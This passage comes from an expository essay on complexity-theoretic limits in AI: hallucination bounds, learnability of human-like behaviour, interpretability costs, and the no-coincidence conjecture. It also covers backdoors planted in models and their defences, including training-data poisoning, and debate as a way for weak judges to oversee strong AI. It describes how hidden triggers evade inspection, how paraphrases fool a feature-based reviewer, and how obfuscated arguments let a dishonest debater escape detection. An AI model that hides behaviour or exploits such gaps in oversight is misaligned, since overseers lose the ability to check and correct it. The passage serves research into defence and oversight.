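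Both theorems concern arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to make mistakes about facts that appear many times in the training data, or in arithmetic, which follows rules. They doubt that their bound explains why models invent references to articles, since most real articles appear in several lists and bibliographies. A model might still get references wrong because it is too small to store every title.

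### Saying "I don't know"

A model that answered "I don't know" whenever it had not seen a birthday would make no false statements. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a model isn't calibrated. In the example, favoured statements would make up all of its output but 80% of real text, so δ would be 20% and the lower bound would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues describe an even simpler system that never hallucinates. It answers the questions its database or calculator can handle and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

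Developers can therefore reduce false statements after the first stage of training, but this makes the model somewhat less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and any other response earns zero, guessing an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

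They propose taking away points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. With a penalty of nine points, answering earns a model that is right with probability c an average of 10c − 9 points, so it should answer only if c is above 90%. This discourages guessing but doesn't supply the missing dates. A model that never guesses will leave some questions unanswered unless it can look up the answers.

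### "Inevitable" by construction

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion by a different method, diagonalisation, which Turing also used to prove that the halting problem is undecidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the construction, which lists all possible language models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The "correct" answer to s₀ is then defined as something other than h₀'s output, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input.

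Abstaining doesn't help, since the theorem counts anything except the correct answer as a hallucination. More training doesn't help either, because the trained model is also somewhere on the list. But the argument works only because it defines the correct answers by what the models output. These answers needn't have anything to do with birthdays, medicine or anything else people ask about. The same construction would show that every calculator must fail, if "correct" could mean any answer the calculator doesn't display. The construction is even more artificial than Gödel_program in Panigrahy and Sharan's proof about accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning, which at least involves a definite question about a program.

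A more elaborate version makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs, but those mistakes can still be rare. A model that was wrong only on inputs number 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make infinitely many mistakes, but only ten among the first billion inputs. The result therefore doesn't support the conclusion in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". The title of a reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), distinguishes between whether mistakes happen and how often.

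Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover hallucinations on problems that models can compute, which include most of the false statements that worry users. The bound from birthdays is more useful for these, because it gives a rate and identifies which facts are at risk.

### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that creating AI with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, that satisfies

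Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a random situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in s. If there are ten possible behaviours and people might show two of them, a random choice succeeds 20% of the time. The program has to beat chance by ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr. Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail most of the time.

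The theorem states that no efficient method can do this. The proof is a reduction from a problem about random examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers. The task is to determine whether some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Dr. Ingenia's method could be run on the examples, and the resulting program tested on new ones. If that program beat chance, there would have to be a short program that predicts every answer. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for Dr. Ingenia would give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

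*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. Dr. Ingenia's data are supposed to come from people, but in the reduction they come from an arbitrary distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method that learned human behaviour might fail on those data and so be no help with Hirahara's problem. The proof shows that no efficient method learns every such distribution, which theorists already believed, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn.

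Guerzhoy makes the gap obvious by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. If the task were to judge whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey, the same proof would show that computers can't learn to do it, which is absurd. It would also show that they can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though neural networks did this years ago.

van Rooij and colleagues argue that their idealised conditions make the result a lower bound on how hard the real task is. Perfect data do make Dr. Ingenia's job easier. But allowing any distribution makes it harder, because, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, it removes structure that learners can use. Human chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess.

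People can follow complicated algorithms, including ciphers whose output no learner could predict, and someone might use this fact to try to repair the proof. Guerzhoy replies that people usually follow such algorithms with pen and paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include their written working. If the data leave out a secret key, it is unsurprising that a learner can't predict the output. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy stresses that he hasn't proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, so it may still be intractable.

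A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), argues from evolution that if it were intractable for any physical process to produce beings that use language, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is less convincing than Guerzhoy's original objection. Hardness theorems describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so success at one size is compatible with P differing from NP. Evolution also had billions of years and did not learn from examples of human behaviour.

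### Forecasts and test scores

van Rooij and colleagues used their theorem to make a forecast. They wrote that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up", and that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind or even one coherent capacity of it.

Scores in mathematics have since risen quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

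The two scores come from partly different problems. The original set had 50 problems, and the corrected version of June 2026 has 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The change in problems can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would mean less than 9% on the rest.

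These results refute the forecast that performance could not scale up, at least for this kind of mathematics. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that solving problems isn't the same as thinking like a person, but their theorem doesn't require a program to do that. The program only has to choose human behaviours slightly more often than chance, and language models already predict the next word that people write far better than chance. So learners have met a similar standard on real human data, at the lengths of text people have tried, even though, according to the theorem, no efficient method can meet its standard on every distribution.

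The worst-case theorem holds if NP is not contained in BPP. It covers every efficiently sampled distribution and descriptions of unlimited length, so a high score on 43 problems can't contradict it. Similarly, a program that solves a large Sudoku doesn't refute the NP-hardness of Sudoku. The score doesn't affect the TC⁰ theorem either, because that theorem covers only answers given in a single pass.

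Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, still argue that human-level general AI is mathematically impossible, because no model can capture the behaviour of systems as complex as people. They dismiss rising benchmark scores because models may have seen the test questions in training, some tests are badly made, and developers optimise for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* gives some evidence for this. It describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, which found that leading models had seen some of the problems before. But the audit also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions, which makes scores too low. Flaws like these are a reason to examine each benchmark separately, but they don't help prove that human-level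 AI is impossible.

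## How much can be learned from a model's weights in reasonable time?

Someone who can read a model's weights can sometimes answer in seconds a question that testing would never answer, for example by adding up the positive weights of a single threshold unit. Aaronson asks what someone can learn from a deep network's weights in polynomial time, beyond what they could learn by running the network.

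Exact verification of a network from its weights is NP-hard. Interpretability researchers usually want to explain how a network produces its outputs instead of verifying it, but some explanations are also hard to compute.

### The cost of explaining one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared models by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for owning a car, and accepts anyone with at least 6. Alice has a job and savings, so the model accepts her with 8 points. Someone might ask three things about this:

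- What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? Losing her job would be enough.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? Her job and savings do so together, whatever else is true of her, but neither does alone.
- Of all the possible applicants with a steady job, how many would the model accept? It would accept seven of the eight, because any one of the other facts brings the total to 6.

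The lender's model is a single threshold unit. Barceló and colleagues also considered ReLU networks and a kind of decision diagram, a flow chart that never asks the same question twice on one path. They obtained these results:

| Question | Decision diagram | Single threshold unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can k changes reverse the decision? | In P | In P | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | In P | In P | coNP-complete |
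| Do any k facts guarantee it? | NP-complete | In P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these facts get a yes? | In P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP. For ReLU networks, the third question belongs in Σ₂ᵖ because checking whether k proposed facts guarantee the decision is itself the coNP-complete question in the row above. #P is the class of problems whose answer is the number of solutions to an NP problem. Counting is hard even for a single unit if its weights have many digits.

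These results support the common belief that simple models are easier to interpret than neural networks, though they don't rank decision diagrams above or below single units. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and it doesn't account for the difficulty of obtaining a simple model. A decision diagram that matches a given network may be exponentially larger than the network, so replacing the network with a diagram can shift the difficulty from interpreting the model to building it.

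### Finding a circuit inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of neurons that reproduces the behaviour on its own. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of this search in networks made of ordinary layers of neurons, which transformers also contain.

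Many versions of the problem of finding a circuit that matches a network are NP-hard, including some that only require a match on inputs the researcher already has. The problem can be harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit then requires accounting for all of them. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. It also remains hard when an approximate answer is acceptable, such as a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one, at least under the definitions of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues studied.

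They found that an easier task, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is tractable. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal stops the circuit from working. It may also contain many neurons it doesn't need. To see why this is easier, suppose someone switches off a network's million neurons one after another in a fixed order. The behaviour is intact with every neuron on and gone with every neuron off, so at some point switching off one more neuron breaks it. A program can find such a point in about 20 runs on a given input by repeatedly halving the range it searches.

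This shows a developer where the circuit can be broken, but the full network may have other neurons that do the same job. A circuit that matches the network on one input may also fail to match it on the next. Adolfi and colleagues use this mismatch to explain "interpretability illusions", in which an explanation looks faithful in an experiment but fails elsewhere. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that the circuits researchers find can change markedly when they paraphrase the prompts, even though the behaviour is the same.

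### Explanations of a stand-in

Many published interpretations of language models come from a second network, which researchers train to imitate part of the model using a short list of active features that people can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable these labels are. In one example, a minor paraphrase of a request about growing a pathogen culture switched its features to ones about workplace culture. A reviewer who relied on the features would have blocked the original request and allowed the paraphrase.

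The stability score compares the 20 most active features before and after a change to the text. It divides the number of features the two lists share by the number that appear in either, so two lists with ten features in common score 0.33. After attackers replaced a single word with a synonym, the score in the worst layer ranged from 0.27 to 0.70 across five families of models. After a full paraphrase, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.38. The stand-in does not cause all of this instability, since GPT-2, the smallest of the models, changed its own prediction of the next word for 21% of the single-word replacements.

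Ladner and Althoff then used a neural-network verifier to prove upper limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates, over a region of similar inputs. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the stand-in for verification cut the proven limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay the same. Verifiers don't yet scale to a whole language model, so each proof starts from a region of inputs estimated separately for that layer, rather than following every possible change from the prompt through the earlier layers.

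### The no-coincidence conjecture

The hardness results are about the worst case, so a network that behaves surprisingly might still have an explanation that someone could check quickly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has turned this idea into a precise conjecture, which *A computational no-coincidence principle* states for reversible circuits. Each gate in such a circuit gives different outputs for different inputs, so the whole circuit does too.

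Take a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier that receives a circuit and a piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

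A count shows how surprising it would be for a random circuit to have property P. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs behave like random strings, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros too, so about 2ⁿ of them should. The chance that none do is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about 1,024 of them should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none of them do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

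Some circuits do have the property for reasons that are easy to check. Suppose a circuit flips the last bit once and never touches it again, while doing something very complicated to all the others. Any input that ends in a zero then gives an output that ends in a one. The advice could be "look at the last bit", and the verifier could confirm the property by reading the list of gates, without running the circuit on any input.

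The verifier can also accept reasons that fall short of proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. The scrambled part then has only 2ⁿ relevant inputs, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of a bad output, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. If the circuits that have the property share nothing else, the verifier has to accept "the first n bits don't change" as a good enough reason, although most such circuits lack the property. This doesn't violate the second condition, because hardly any random circuits leave n bits unchanged.

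If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few theorists believe. To see the connection, take any ordinary circuit D with n inputs. Build a reversible circuit that divides its 3n bits into blocks x, y and z, leaves them all alone if D outputs 1 on x, and flips every bit of z otherwise. When z starts as zeros, it ends as zeros exactly when D outputs 1. The new circuit therefore has the property if and only if D never outputs 1, and deciding that is coNP-hard. (ARC's post gives the condition the wrong way round, but this slip doesn't affect its conclusion.)

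The conjecture is weaker than NP = coNP and would follow from it, so disproving the conjecture would also prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP. Proving the conjecture may be no easier. The Alignment Research Center suspects that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) nevertheless lists a proof as a research goal in its *Computational Complexity Theory*.

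### Reasons to believe it and to doubt it

ARC believes the conjecture mainly because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but if 11% of its digits were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. In one known case, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, although their proofs depend on unproved assumptions.

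A trained language model is surprising in a similar way, because it predicts text far better than a network with random weights. ARC wants to explain this performance completely from the model's structure, but doesn't require that people understand the explanation. A program could use the explanation to estimate the risk of rare failures, or to notice when the model produces an ordinary-looking answer for an unusual reason.

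Aaronson is sceptical. He thinks a network with such an unlikely property may, by default, have it for a "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Gowers's principle draws on coincidences that mathematicians have noticed and thought about, whereas the conjecture covers every circuit with the property, including ones nobody will ever build, so a single exception of each size would refute it.

A proof of the conjecture would show that good advice exists, but not that anyone can find it in reasonable time. For example, a designer could hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour behind a secret key. This would not contradict the conjecture, because the key itself could serve as the advice, but the proof would not help an auditor who doesn't have the key.

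Developers may have an advantage in learning about a model from its weights, because they watched the model being trained. Aaronson reports that Eric Neyman of ARC asked whether a short summary of the training process could always replace the full record for this purpose. Aaronson's possible counterexample uses RSA, a widely used cipher. A suitable summary exists in that example, but computing it seems to require factoring a large number.

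### Which random networks look random?

Aaronson's version of the conjecture replaces the circuit with a neural network that has 2n binary inputs and n outputs. The network has the required property if every possible input makes at least one output positive. An all-negative output represents something terrible. In a network with random weights, each output is negative about half the time, so a given input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making all n negative. There are 2²ⁿ possible inputs, so the chance that none of them does this is again about e^(−2ⁿ). One input that makes every output negative would show that a network lacks the property. The conjecture is that whenever a network has the property, there is also short, checkable evidence of it, good enough for 99% confidence.

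This count assumes that the network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when this holds for very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights. The outputs become nearly independent as layers are added exactly when the activation function, the rule each unit applies to its weighted sum, is nonlinear and has an average of zero over a standard Gaussian input.

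ReLU fails this test because it never outputs a negative number. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for every input. This means it will usually have the property unless all n outputs happen to be negative, so having the property is not a coincidence.

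If each unit subtracts 1/√(2π) from its ReLU output, its average output becomes zero. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and continues towards zero. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve through the origin, needs no adjustment because its average output is already zero.

Dunbar and Aaronson's paper ends with a version of the conjecture that has n inputs instead of 2n, which appears to be a mistake. With n inputs there are only 2ⁿ possible input strings, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so about 37% of random networks would have the property if the outputs were independent. A verifier that accepted all of these could not reject 99% of random networks. Aaronson's version with 2n inputs avoids this problem.

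Their theorem makes the question meaningful for neural networks but doesn't answer it, and they take no position on the answer. The proof relies on an approximation from physics and may require networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep. The theorem also concerns random weights, and training changes weights in ways that nobody can yet describe as simply.

ARC has also been working on a more practical use of the weights. According to Aaronson, it is trying to estimate a network's average output from its structure, with methods that can compete with running the network on samples. For a single ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input, the average is easy to calculate exactly, as 1/√(2π), while an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. The same approach would be most useful for rare failures, which random tests rarely trigger. AISI lists methods for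 estimating rare probabilities among its open problems, and says it would welcome even methods too slow to use.

### Defending against hidden behaviour

Under cryptographic assumptions, some models can have hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection can find, though Aaronson reports technical problems with the best-known proof. Theorists have responded by asking when a defender can be safe without finding it.

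In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano and colleagues study a game in which an attacker picks a function that behaves normally except on a few inputs, and a defender must notice when one of those inputs, the trigger, arrives. Their main results, as summarised in Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), are that any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from examples is also efficiently defendable, but that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, is possible.

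In the first result, the defender runs the suspect model on random inputs and trains a new model on its answers. Suppose the hidden behaviour affects one input in a million, and 10,000 examples are enough to train a new model that is right 99% of the time. There is a 99% chance that none of those examples show the hidden behaviour, in which case the new model has no examples of it to learn from. When an input contains the trigger, the suspect model gives the attacker's answer and the new model probably gives the normal one. The defender detects the hidden behaviour from this disagreement.

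This defence works because the trigger in the game is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose it freely might look for an input that the new model also gets wrong. The defender must also be able to learn the model's normal behaviour from scratch, and someone who can do that has less need for the suspect model. AISI therefore asks for a natural class of models that is defendable but not learnable, which nobody has identified yet.

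A second approach removes hidden behaviour without trying to find it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. The approach builds on a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs.

For example, suppose the right answer for a pair of numbers (a, b) is the last two digits of 3a + 7b. A supplier's model is right for 99% of pairs, but the supplier may have chosen which ones it gets wrong. A user who wants the answer for (20, 5) doesn't ask for it directly:

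1. The user picks a random pair, such as (61, 90), and adds it to (20, 5), which gives (81, 95).
2. The model answers 8 for (81, 95) and 13 for (61, 90).
3. The user subtracts 13 from 8 and keeps the last two digits, counting down from 100 when the result is negative. This gives 95, which is correct, because 3 × 20 + 7 × 5 = 95.

Each question, taken on its own, is a random pair (numbers above 99 start again from 0). So whichever pairs the supplier chose, at least one of the two answers is wrong with probability at most 2%. If the user repeats the procedure 15 times with new random pairs and takes the majority answer, the result is wrong less than once in a billion times. The user can do this without seeing the weights or knowing what the supplier might have hidden.

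The method relies on a pattern in the true answers that connects distant inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of it work when the answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. These assumptions restrict the true answers but not the supplier's model, which can be arbitrarily malicious. Some assumption is necessary, because they also show that no such method works for every distribution of data. Nobody knows a similar pattern for the right replies to prompts, so the method doesn't yet apply to language models.

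The defence known as randomised smoothing runs the model on many slightly noisy copies of an input and combines the answers. This protects against errors at isolated points, but a supplier can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers to all inputs near a chosen one, without noticeably lowering overall accuracy.

### Hidden behaviour that comes from training data

In most published attacks on language models, the attacker adds training examples in which certain prompts get a bad response, rather than writing the weights directly. Kaneko argues in an October preprint that hidden behaviour installed this way can't have the protection of a cipher.

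Suppose the attacker uses a secret rule to decide which prompts are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels of the examples. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could therefore run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, training can't install it either.

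Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on only one of the numbers. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models recognised it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule was of a kind used in cryptography, and both sides did no better than chance on new lists. The attacker's models still got more than 80% of their training examples right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. For three attacks from earlier research, attackers and defenders again did about equally well.

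The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, correctly labelled. If triggers are rare, finding them is the same search problem that makes black-box testing so difficult. Kaneko tried generating examples by searching for triggers in the compromised model itself. This worked well when a trigger consisted of one or two secret strings, but when it required ten, most runs failed to recover the rule from 10,000 examples.

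The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or interfere with the randomness used in training. Nor can it rule out that an accidental quirk of a model is hard to reconstruct, since the quirk might depend on the random initial weights. The theorem is still good news for defenders, because it means that no cryptographic barrier protects the best-known way of installing hidden behaviour in language models from someone who has the right examples.

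### What new mathematics could change

The refutation of ETH does not affect the NP-hardness results about explanations and circuits, but it weakens the support for the claim that shallow networks remain hard. Adolfi and colleagues show that no algorithm can confine the exponential part of its running time to the network's depth, unless two classes called FPT and W[1] are equal. ETH implied that these classes are different. Its refutation removes that argument, though no one has proved that the classes are equal.

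The proof of undetectable hidden behaviour that Aaronson questions relies on two other assumptions. One is that a version of "learning with errors", the problem of recovering secret numbers from many equations that are only approximately true, is hard to solve. The other is that it is hard to find a large group of people who all know one another when the group has been planted in a random network of acquaintances. Kaneko's hard rule is also based on learning with errors, but the experiment used only 16 numbers, so the difficulty there came from how neural networks learn. The negative result of Christiano and colleagues assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible.

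If ETH is false, that does not by itself refute any of these assumptions in their basic form, which rules out only polynomial-time attacks, because a subexponential algorithm can still be slower than any polynomial. Faster algorithms could still make longer keys necessary. A polynomial-time attack would help defenders, because hidden behaviour would lose some of its protection. The two defences, training a new model on the suspect model's answers and correcting answers with random questions, would keep working because neither relies on a secure cipher.

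## Can proofs guarantee that a weaker judge can oversee a stronger AI?

A weak party can get reliable answers from a powerful one it doesn't trust, for example by using random questions to correct a supplier's answers. The general theory is that of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a prover with a great deal. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and the verifier should almost always reject a false one, whatever the prover does.

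Suppose Alice claims that two wines taste different, but Bob can't tell them apart. Bob secretly tosses a coin to decide which wine to pour, and Alice names it. If the wines were identical, she would name 20 glasses in a row correctly less than once in a million attempts. If she gets all 20 right, Bob has strong evidence of a difference he can't taste.

### Questioning a single prover

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. The method turns logic into arithmetic. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, "x or y" has the value x + y − xy. Suppose the prover claims that three of the four combinations make "x or y" true, so that the four values add up to 3:

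1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the result as a formula in x alone, which is x + 1.
2. The verifier checks that this formula gives a total of 3 for x = 0 and x = 1.
3. The verifier picks a random number for x, such as 17, for which the formula gives 18. It then works out the sum over y directly, as 17 + 1 = 18, and accepts.

A prover who claimed a total of 4 would have to send a different formula, such as x + 1.5. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so checking a random x will almost certainly expose the lie. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds, one for each variable.

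This method doesn't work for human judgement. People can say whether a clause in a contract is fair, but not what their verdict would be if "fair" had the value 17. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat human judgement as a black-box oracle, like those in Baker, Gill and Solovay's proofs, and point out that IP = PSPACE is false when computations can consult such an oracle.

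An AI might claim that every clause in a 10,000-clause contract is fair even when one is not. A judge who reads 100 clauses at random will miss the unfair one 99% of the time. But a second AI, rewarded for finding unfair clauses, can point to it, so the judge has to read only that clause.

### Debate with perfect players

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one wins. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To find out what debate could achieve in theory, Irving and his colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and assumed that both systems play perfectly.

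A small logical game shows how such a judge can settle a question without examining every possibility. Alice claims that there is a value of a such that, for every value of b, there is a value of c that meets three conditions:

1. a or b
2. b or c
3. not-b or not-c

Alice chooses a, Bob chooses b, and then Alice chooses c. She has to start with a = 1, because otherwise Bob could break the first condition with b = 0. If Bob chooses b = 1, she chooses c = 0. The judge puts these values into the conditions, finds that they all hold and declares Alice the winner. If Bob had chosen b = 0, Alice would have won with c = 1. The judge checks only the final position, not the moves the players could have made instead.

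The order of play matters. If Alice had to choose c before Bob chose b, her claim would be false, and Bob would win by copying her value of c.

With one statement from Alice, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in NP, and a reply from Bob extends this to Σ₂ᵖ. With a polynomial number of turns, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. To see why, take the computer with 300 bits of memory, which could need more than 10⁷³ years to simulate. Alice claims that it will have printed "yes" after 2³⁰⁰ steps. The debate proceeds as follows:

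1. Alice writes down what the memory will contain halfway through the run.
2. Bob says which half of the run she has described wrongly.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half until a single step is left, which the judge checks.

The debate takes only 300 rounds. If Alice's original claim is true, she can tell the truth throughout. If it is false, at least one of the two halves must be wrong in every round, so Bob can follow the error down to one false step. The same argument works for any program that uses a polynomial amount of memory. It also works if the program consults a black box, because the judge only has to consult the box for the last step.

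However, Alice can't write down the halfway contents unless she knows the result of about 10⁹⁰ steps. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. If Bob picks the wrong half even once, a lie can go undetected. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image and revealed six pixels between them to a judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of debates. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a particular wrong digit in advance. The experiment tests whether debate can help a judge that has less information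 than the debaters, rather than one that is less intelligent.

### Lies that nobody can locate

Debaters with limited computing power face a further problem, called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that neither side can find the false part.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. A fast test shows both Alice and her opponent, Bob, that the number isn't prime. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to say which. If he guesses, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones. Bob would have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row to expose her.

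Here a debater can lie more easily than an opponent can refute the lie. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had also arisen in experiments with human debaters.

### Making the debaters show every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument:

1. Alice writes down every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, reading only the earlier parts it relies on.

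Alice can no longer use the trick with the prime number, because she would have to write out a check for each of about 10³⁰⁰ possible factors.

Doubly-efficient debate is so named because both the honest debaters and the judge can work quickly. For an argument with T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and the judge needs time proportional to l log T, where l is the length of a question put to a human. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, because the honest debater can go through the T steps and find the mistake.

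This result assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. A second version allows for disagreement. Suppose an AI is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice estimates that 75% of people would find a flaw in a certain study. If Bob disagrees, he stops the debate and the judge polls people about that study. Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. If Bob accepts her estimate, they each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine whether the study counts as flawed, so neither can control the outcome.

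The theorem for this version assumes stability, meaning that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most a small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The judge then needs a number of human judgements proportional to K², and each honest debater needs time proportional to K²T log T. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability.

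K can be large. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if people approve all 1,000 of its steps. If the chance of approval for each step falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of approval for the whole plan falls from 100% to 37%, so K must be more than 600. K² is then far more than 1,000, so the judge might as well check every step.

Even when K is 1, the protocol as written polls people about 20 million times on the disputed step. This number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it is far too large for training an AI. A tighter proof might reduce it.

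The theorems also require an argument that people could check in full given enough time. They don't cover an AI that reaches a correct conclusion by intuition and can't justify it step by step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list this as an open problem, along with what happens when human judgement is systematically wrong on some questions.

### Betting on the parts of an argument

Writing out every step may be expensive. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims into parts, but no longer require Bob to find the false one. Alice first answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four steps:

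1. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim it concerns into q subclaims.
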